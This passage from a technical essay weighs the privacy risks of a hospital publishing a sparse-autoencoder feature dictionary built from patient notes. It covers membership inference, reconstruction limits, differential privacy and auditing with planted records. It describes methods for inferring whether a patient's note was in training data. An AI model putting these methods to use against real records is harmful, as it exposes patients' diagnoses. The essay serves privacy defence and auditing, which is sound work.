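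An outsider without the fine-tuned model might get something similar from the dictionary. If the hospital publishes each feature's average strength along with the decoder, the outsider can multiply the two and add the constant c to approximate the model's average activation on the notes. This average probably reveals the subject of the notes but very little about any single patient.

### Reading text from the weights

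None of these experiments rebuilt training text from a dictionary's weights alone, and no published study seems to have done so. A decoder direction is a list of numbers, and connecting it to words requires the model. An attacker who has the model can find the words that each direction makes more likely. Minder and colleagues did this for their activation differences with two tools, and the results included "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on financial advice. The same tools would give a short list of words for each feature in a dictionary, much like an automatic label.

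A list of words for each feature is far from enough to reconstruct a patient's note, because the weights do not show which features were active together in a note, or in what order. The attacker could use a feature's direction to make the model write about a subject, but the result would normally be an invented note. If the fine-tuned model did produce a real note, it would be one the model had memorized, and Ronaghi and colleagues showed that prompting can extract memorized text without a dictionary.

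### Membership inference on topic models

Manzonelli and colleagues' attack on topic models is probably the closest anyone has come to attacking a released feature dictionary. A topic model, like a feature dictionary, consists of patterns learned from a whole corpus. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, so one topic might assign high probabilities to "kidney", "dialysis" and "transplant". The model treats every document as a mixture of topics and ignores word order. The attacker sees only each topic's word probabilities, not the mixture of topics in any document.

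The attack measures how well the published topics can explain a document d. If Φ(z, w) is the probability of word w in topic z, and θ(z) is the share of topic z in the document, the attacker finds the mixture that makes the document most likely:

ζ(d) = max Σ log Σ θ(z) Φ(z, w)

The maximum is over all possible mixtures θ, the outer sum is over the words in the document, and the inner sum is over topics. A document usually fits a model a little better if the model was trained on it. But some documents fit any model well, so the attacker needs a comparison. Manzonelli and colleagues trained 128 topic models on similar data, some with the document and some without, and checked which group's scores were closer to the published model's score.

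When set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of other documents, the attack detected 12.8% of training documents for tweets about news events, 21.1% for newsgroup posts and 44.9% for papers from an AI conference. The best earlier attack detected at most 1.7%. More topics made the new attack stronger. On the conference papers, it detected 31.8% with five topics and 72.5% with 25. Long documents and those with many rare words were the easiest to detect.

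These numbers probably overstate the risk from an outsider, because the comparison models were trained on some of the same documents as the target model. Manzonelli and colleagues did this because their datasets were small, and they don't expect that training the comparison models on separate documents would change the results much.

An attacker could adapt the method to a feature dictionary by running a candidate note through the model and measuring how accurately the dictionary reproduces its activations. The dictionary should be slightly more accurate on notes from its training data. Training other dictionaries for comparison would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of their dictionaries, so training 128 would take about 64 days on one processor, or a week on nine or ten. The attacker would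 have to train them only once, because a variant of Manzonelli and colleagues' attack uses the same comparison models for every document and was nearly as accurate.

Nobody seems to have tried this, and the result is hard to predict. A feature dictionary has thousands of features instead of 25 topics, so it has far more room to capture details of individual notes. But the hospital's corpus might be hundreds of times larger than the ones in these tests, so each note would have less influence. An attacker without the fine-tuned model would have to use the public one, which would add error.

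### Whether membership matters

Some privacy researchers think studies of membership inference exaggerate the danger. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, gives the example of Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age and job, and finds that a record matching them was in the data. If the data covers only part of the population, the record could belong to somebody else with the same age and job, so Neil can plausibly deny it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice has learned nothing, because she already knew Neil was in it.

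This argument works well for tables with a few columns but much less well for text, because two people can easily share an age and a job but are very unlikely to share a 2,600-token medical note. If Alice has a copy of Neil's discharge letter and an attack reliably shows that this letter was in the data, Neil can hardly claim it was someone else's. Few strangers would have the letter, but relatives, insurers or former partners might.

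The critics also doubt that the attacks are reliable. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* *Inference Attacks*, set five conditions for a genuine threat:

- the data must allow a sensitive disclosure
- the target model must not be badly overfitted, meaning much better on its training data than on new data
- the model must be good enough that someone would really use it
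- at least 95% of the people whom the attack identifies as members must be members
- the attack must be affordable

They reviewed well-known attacks on classifiers and found none that met all the conditions. For the 95% condition, they assume that 10% of the people an attacker checks are members. If p is this share, TPR is the share of members the attack detects and FPR is the share of others it wrongly accuses, then the chance that an accusation is right is

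p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

The table applies this formula to Manzonelli and colleagues' results and to those of a newer attack on fine-tuned language models from *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026). The FPR is 0.1% throughout.

| Target | Members detected | Accusations that are right if 10% are members | If 1% are members |
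|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model, tweets | 12.8% | 93% | 56% |
| Topic model, newsgroup posts | 21.1% | 96% | 68% |
| Topic model, 25 topics, conference papers | 72.5% | 99% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned language models | 17.1% | 95% | 63% |

Under the critics' own assumption, three of the four meet the reliability condition and the fourth just misses it. At 1%, none does. That figure may be more realistic for a stranger who tests a whole town, but a relative who already knows that the patient attends the hospital starts with much better odds. A 95% threshold is also very strict, since an employer who becomes 63% sure that an applicant was in an addiction study may not wait for better evidence.

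Ilić and colleagues' attack also weakens the argument that such attacks take too many resources. They trained one small classifier on a variety of public models and used it on models it had never seen, so an attacker does not have to train new comparison models for every target. The average AUC was 0.908 on unseen models of the standard type. But the attack requires the output scores of both the fine-tuned and the original model, so someone who has only a dictionary cannot use it.

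The difference between this result and Nemecek and colleagues' near-chance result on a medical model shows how much results depend on the attack, the model and the training. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), high scores often have causes other than memorisation. For example, if all the training notes date from before 2024 and all the others from later, a detector can score well just by recognising newer drug names.

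Even a perfectly reliable attack may reveal very little. If the hospital's notes come from all the patients of its family doctors, membership shows only that someone has been to the doctor. Domingo-Ferrer accepts, as do Jebreel and colleagues, that membership reveals more when everyone in the data has the same sensitive condition, as in NIST's example of a rare disease. If the dictionary came from an HIV clinic, an attacker could learn a patient's diagnosis by testing an old letter about the patient's broken wrist, as long as the clinic had kept a copy.

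An attacker can also use membership inference to learn new facts by testing several versions of a record. Domingo-Ferrer describes testing the same person's record with AIDS as the diagnosis, then with cancer and so on, to see which version was in the data. Manzonelli and colleagues' attack could not tell the obstetric sentence from a version with "mother" and "baby" swapped, because both have the same word counts and would get the same score. A similar attack on a feature dictionary might tell them apart, since a model's activations depend on word order.

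## Whether information loss puts a limit on the leak

Comparing releases on a single scale of information loss only works if someone could compute one of them from the other. Both sides in the hospital's case might still make this comparison, because research on recovering text from counts goes back decades while research on feature dictionaries has barely started. The privacy officer might argue that n-gram counts lose information and attackers still recover whole pages from them, so a dictionary must leak too. The researchers might reply that a dictionary loses far more information than a table of five-gram counts, so it must leak less.

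### When one release limits another

The amount of information that a summary S contains about a text X is their mutual information:

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Suppose someone computes a further summary T from S without going back to the text. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that

I(X; T) ≤ I(X; S)

The computation may use random numbers, as long as they are independent of the text. The inequality holds because anyone who has S can compute T and then carry out any attack that works on T. The same reasoning applies to attackers who only want to learn a diagnosis or whether a note was in the data.

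For example, software builds a topic model from each document's bag of words, so the model can't reveal more than those bags do. The limit comes from the counts for each document, not the totals for the whole corpus, because two corpora with the same totals can distribute their words differently across documents and produce different topics.

A feature dictionary has no such relationship to n-gram counts, because the two are derived from the notes separately. The dictionary comes from the activations of the hospital's model, which learns from notes with their words in order. Suppose one clinic has 500 notes that say "the mother was positive and the baby was negative", and a second clinic has the same notes with "mother" and "baby" swapped. The bigram counts are identical, but the first clinic's model could develop a feature for infected mothers and the second's a feature for infected babies,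 and the labels would show the difference. A dictionary could therefore reveal a fact that can't be recovered from a much larger bigram table. The reverse can also happen, since the table gives the exact count of a rare surname that the dictionary may not represent.

Results on n-gram counts apply to any part of the dictionary from which an outsider could calculate such counts. An outsider can count the n-grams in a 100-token snippet directly. The activation frequencies of first-layer features that respond to single tokens are nearly word counts for the corpus, so an attack on those word counts should also work on the frequencies. For features in deeper layers, there is usually no way to calculate n-gram counts.

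The fine-tuned model sets a more useful limit, because a dictionary trained on public text can't reveal more about the notes than the model's weights do. Training the dictionary on the notes themselves removes this limit.

Synthetic text is a release of the same kind. An organisation fine-tunes a model on private text, has it write new text and publishes only that. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this reveals about the private text, using film reviews and news articles. An attacker who had only the synthetic text could infer whether a text was in the training data with an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. Publishing only synthetic text reduced the leak considerably but did not remove it. When Meeus and colleagues planted artificial texts in the training data, a planted text had to occur eight times as often to be as easy to detect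 from the synthetic text as from the model.

The inequality doesn't show how large the reduction will be. In experiments on images, Hoefler and colleagues found that making activations sparser reduced the amount of data sent much faster than it reduced the leak. So a hospital that publishes a tenth as many numbers may not have removed nine-tenths of the risk.

### What n-gram checks miss

Organisations also use n-grams to check what a model could have learned, for example by looking for training text that shares a run of five tokens with a patient's note. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can reproduce a text even when this kind of check finds no match.

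Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted all of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

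A stricter filter deleted every 50-token stretch of training text that shared any run of five tokens with a listed sequence. The new model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates every time. One surviving sequence was a version of the Declaration of Independence that says "all men (and women) are created equal". Deleting that version left many others from which the model could learn nearly the same words. With the strict filter, most of the sequences that survived were predictable patterns, such as a list of months. The researchers found no case in which the model had reproduced a text without a similar source or an obvious pattern to follow.

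They also hid texts from the check on purpose. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. From each passage they made up to 2,000 altered copies that shared no run of n tokens with the original, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. Since each copy had lost different tokens, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could learn to complete the passage word for word. Randomly changing the capitalisation also worked well, because it changes the tokens that make up the words.

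Another method kept short fragments of the passage intact and surrounded them with random tokens. This was much less effective. The models mostly failed to learn the passage from fragments of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with fragments of 100. Yet a graph algorithm could usually rebuild a text very easily from a table of its 25-word runs. What an algorithm can recover from n-gram counts is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from similar fragments. Models can also do better than the algorithm, learning a text from data that passes an n-gram check.

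The near-duplicates matter most for the hospital. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the hospital deletes one of her notes from the training data. If her doctor copied most of it into the next visit's note and changed a few words, the model may still learn to complete the deleted version. An n-gram check of the published labels can also miss a leak, because a label can describe an unusual case without repeating any of the note's wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that standard methods for removing test questions for AI models from training data missed most of the items that had the same meaning in different words.

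### Whether a dictionary is too small to hold the notes

Counting bits showed that a few probe scores can be too small to identify a long note. The same approach gives no protection for a dictionary's weights. Consider a dictionary of 16,384 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. The encoder and decoder together have

2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75.5 million weights

or about 1.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. A million words of private notes contain about 10 million bits, at a generous 10 bits per word. The weights have room for 120 times as much, so the limit excludes nothing.

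For a larger collection, the limit excludes very little. Ronaghi and colleagues' 980 million tokens contain 3.9 billion bits at 4 bits per token and 9.8 billion at 10. The weights could not hold all of that, but they could hold between an eighth and a third. Patients can't know which part that would be, so the limit can't reassure them.

A weight probably can't store 16 useful bits about the training data, so a fairer calculation needs a measured capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. These contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average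 capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits held no training data.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on its own small models and estimated 0.78 bits per parameter. The table applies each figure to the dictionary.

| Bits per weight | Total capacity of the dictionary | Compared with a million words of notes |
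|---|---|---|
| 16, the stored size | 1.2 billion bits | 120 times as large |
| 3.6, from Morris and colleagues | 272 million bits | 27 times as large |
| 0.78, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 59 million bits | 6 times as large |

The dictionary would be too small to hold a million words only if its capacity were below about 0.13 bits per weight. Both measured figures come from language models, which learn to predict tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, and nobody seems to have measured how much text it can memorise. Its capacity could be far below 0.13 bits per weight, but it would take an experiment to find out.

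Even a measured capacity would not protect individual patients. Morris and colleagues prove that for independent records X₁ to Xₙ

Σ mem(Xᵢ) ≤ mem(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(model)

where mem is the information that the model holds about the data beyond general patterns, and H(model) is the entropy of the trained model. This limits the total and says nothing about how it is shared out. If we apply 3.6 bits per weight to Ronaghi and colleagues' 378,035 notes, the average is about 720 bits per note. A typical note contains around 10,000 bits, so an even split would cover about 7% of each one. But the same total could also hold 26,000 notes in full and nothing from the rest.

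An average of 720 bits is also far more than the single bit an attacker needs to learn whether a patient was in the data. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests, membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 even though they could not extract any of the training text. They predict that membership inference will fail for the average text in most modern language models, because the training data is so large compared with the model. That prediction doesn't cover unusual texts, and a hospital's notes are a much smaller collection than the training data of those models.

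### A guarantee about one patient

Differential privacy ignores how much information a release contains and limits only the effect of any one person's data. Formally, let M be the whole procedure that produces a release from the notes, including its random choices. Let D be the full set of notes and D′ the same set without one patient's notes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

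for every such pair, in either order, and for every set R of possible releases. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no release can become more than about 11% more likely because Maria Lopez's notes are in the data. If ε is 8, it can become nearly 3,000 times more likely. The constant δ is a small allowance for failure.

The guarantee has to cover all of a patient's notes together. If a hospital protects each note with an ε of 1, a patient with 14 notes has an ε of 14, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 1.2 million.

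Organisations usually train a model this way with a method called DP-SGD. At each step, the software calculates how each record in a batch would change the model and scales down any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise to hide the effect of any one record, and updates the model. The hospital must keep the random seed for this noise secret, because anyone who had it could regenerate the noise and subtract it.

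The most important property for a dictionary is post-processing. If someone applies any function g to the release without using the private data again, the result has the same guarantee. This holds because g(M(D)) falls in a set T exactly when M(D) falls in the set of releases that g sends to T, and the definition already covers that set.

So if the hospital fine-tunes its model privately and trains the dictionary on public text, the model's guarantee also covers the dictionary. It doesn't matter how many features the dictionary has, how the researchers label them or what attack someone invents later. But every part that uses the notes again needs protection of its own:

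| Part of the release | Made from a privately trained model and public text | Made using the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Covered by the model's guarantee | Need private training of the autoencoder |
| Labels | Covered | Must come from statistics that are already private |
| Frequencies and co-activation counts | Covered | Need added noise |
| Snippets | Covered | No private way to print a patient's unique passage reliably |

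If the model has an ε of 2 and the hospital uses another 2 on the autoencoder and 1 on the frequencies, the simplest accounting adds these values and gives the whole release an ε of 5.

Snippets are the hardest part to release under differential privacy. Suppose a passage occurs only in Maria Lopez's notes and is too unusual for any procedure to produce by chance. A procedure run without her notes has zero probability of printing it, so differential privacy allows a probability of at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ when her notes are included. If δ is one in a million, a private procedure can print the passage at most one time in a million, however large ε is.

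Frequencies are easier to protect. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with each of 4,000 features. One patient can change every count by 1, so the list of counts can move by a distance of up to √4,000, or about 63. *N-grams Bayesian Differential Privacy* gives a standard formula for the noise, whose standard deviation must exceed

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × 63 / ε

With ε just below 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noise is about 335 patients. That hardly matters for a feature that 10,000 patients have, but it hides one that only 20 have. For the 8 million possible pairs of features, the noise rises to about 15,000 patients, more than half of Ronaghi and colleagues' collection. The hospital would have to publish far fewer pairs or limit how many each patient can contribute.

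### Private n-gram lists

Researchers applied these ideas to n-grams well before anyone proposed them for feature dictionaries. Cutoffs and invented n-grams make reconstruction harder but offer no formal guarantee. In 2021, Kim and colleagues published a method with a formal guarantee that produces a list of common n-grams without their counts.

The method starts with single words. Each user contributes a limited number of them, and a user who contributes more gives each one less weight. The method adds up the weights, adds noise to each total and keeps the words that pass a threshold. It then considers only two-word phrases made of words it kept, and so on up to nine words. This avoids a lot of noise, because a long phrase can't be common unless the shorter phrases inside it are common too. On 3.8 million Reddit posts, with an ε of 4, the method recovered most of the long n-grams that at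 least 100 people had used.

The list can include some phrases that nobody wrote, because noise can push a total of zero above the threshold. Kim and colleagues set their thresholds to keep these to about 1%. Post-processing also allows the software to publish shorter phrases without adding risk, since anyone can read the seven-word runs inside an eight-word run it has already released.

The hospital could use a similar method to decide which features to describe. It would publish a label only if a noisy count of patients with the feature was high enough, and it would write the label from other private statistics. This would leave out most rare features, which would disappoint researchers interested in rare diseases.

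### How much protection a given ε provides

An ε of 8 sounds weak, since it allows a factor of nearly 3,000. Whether it is too weak depends on what the attacker wants. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, explain that when δ is zero

γ ≤ e^ε · κ

where κ is the attacker's chance of success before seeing the release and γ is the chance afterwards. An attacker who guesses a random eight-digit account number starts with a chance of one in 100 million. With an ε of 8, the release can raise this to at most about one in 34,000. But if the attacker wants to know which of 100 equally likely diagnoses a patient has, the starting chance is 1%, and an ε of 8 gives no limit at all. With an ε of 1, the chance can rise to at most 2.7%.

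A weak guarantee can therefore protect a note's exact wording quite well but its main fact very badly. The protection also depends on how the hospital trained the model. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker ten equally likely images, one of which was in the training data, and kept ε at 4. When each training step used about 1% of the records, the attacker's chance of picking the right image was at most about 20%. When nearly every step used every record, the limit was about 35%, and an actual attack succeeded 32% of the time.

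This attacker knew every other training record and saw every update to the model. A reader of the hospital's dictionary would know much less. In *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) derive limits for more realistic attackers, who have no prior knowledge of the data. They hope these limits will help organisations choose a suitable level of privacy. Such limits would apply to a stranger but not to a billing clerk or a patient's relative.

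Tests on real language models have had mixed results. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the public model Pythia 1B on several kinds of text and tried to infer whether particular texts were in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the average AUC over four fine-tuning methods. In the stronger attack, the attacker fine-tuned a comparison model on similar private text. In the weaker one, the attacker compared the fine-tuned model with the public original.

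| Fine-tuning text | Attack | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the model's original training data | Stronger | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Similar to the model's original training data | Weaker | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Different (chats and German Wikipedia) | Stronger | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Different (chats and German Wikipedia) | Weaker | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both attacks worked well without private training, but private training with an ε of 8 reduced the weaker one almost to guessing. Text that resembled the model's original training data leaked more, even when the model had never seen it before. Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data needs an ε below 0.1.

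The last column needs some caution, because an ε of 0.1 should prevent an AUC as high as 0.64. If membership is random and each record's own effect is the only clue, the definition limits the AUC to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 0.525 for an ε of 0.1, apart from a tiny amount for δ. The higher scores must partly reflect something else. One possibility is a difference between the groups of texts used as members and non-members. Another is that Marek and colleagues tried several attack settings and reported the best result. The figures for an ε of 8 don't have this problem, since the limit there is above 0.999.

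The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. If some of a patient's story was already in the public model's training data, for example in a news report, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

### Testing a release with planted records

A hospital that doesn't use differential privacy, or uses it with a large ε, can test its release by adding records of invented patients, which security researchers call canaries, to the training data. The test compares these with similar records that were left out, so nobody has to guess what an attacker could have known without the release. No published study seems to have done this for a feature dictionary, but work on synthetic text provides a good template.

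In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 6,000 unusual but mostly coherent texts. They planted a random 3,000 in a collection of Enron e-mails and held out the rest. They fine-tuned a model on this collection and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic e-mails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic e-mails alone and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the planted texts than to the held-out ones. It did, by a clear margin, although attacking the fine-tuned model directly worked much better.

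They tested reconstruction similarly, by giving the second model the first 50 tokens of a text and asking for the next ten. To remove lucky guesses, they subtracted the successes on held-out texts from those on planted texts. They could still recover some planted endings from the synthetic e-mails.

To test a dictionary, the hospital could invent 2,000 patients, some with one note and others with 30, to show how repetition affects the leak. It would add a random half of them to the real data before fine-tuning the model and training the dictionary, then build the release as planned, with weights, labels, snippets and statistics. A test team that doesn't know which invented patients were added would receive only the release and whatever a real outsider might have, such as the public model or part of a discharge letter.

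The team could search the snippets and labels for names and phrases, measure how accurately the dictionary reproduces the activations of each invented note, and test whether the published frequencies are skewed towards a patient's features. It should also attack the fine-tuned model directly. If the model leaks and the dictionary doesn't, the dictionary has probably filtered out the private details. If neither leaks, the model may not have memorized the planted records.

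The test's result may depend on which invented records the hospital uses. Meeus and colleagues found that very strange texts are easy to detect in a model but rarely affect the synthetic text it generates. Texts with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending affected it more. The same might be true of a dictionary, since random characters may not activate any medical feature strongly enough to appear on its page. An ordinary note about chest pain that ends with an invented name and a strange accident would be a more realistic test. The hospital should include several types of record, because nobody knows which is most likely to leak.

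Planting 1,000 patients in a single training run means that planted and held-out patients can be compared using the same dictionary. If one dictionary were trained with a patient's notes and another without, any difference between them could be due to chance, because features vary from one training run to the next, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns.

The planted patients would also distort the real release, especially if they had rare diseases. For synthetic text, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) suggests training one model with canaries for the test and an otherwise identical one without them for release. The hospital could do the same with its dictionary, but it would then be testing the procedure, not the exact dictionary it publishes. It should still check every snippet in the final version, since these may differ from those in the test.

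Researchers could start with models already trained on planted texts. *Hubble* (2025), which provides open models for studying memorisation, inserted texts into the training data a known number of times and removed other documents with large n-gram overlaps. Training dictionaries on these models would show how much of the planted text is detectable from features, without using real medical notes. Near-duplicates could still have escaped the n-gram filter, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

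The results can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't establish one. Suppose an attack flags 300 of 3,000 planted records and 30 of 3,000 held-out ones. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the definition of differential privacy requires e^ε to be at least 10, so any claim of an ε below 2.3 is false. If the attack recovers none of the 3,000 planted records, the hospital can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate on similar records is below about 0.1%. A better attack could still succeed, and so could the same attack on a patient whose notes are more unusual than any of the planted records.
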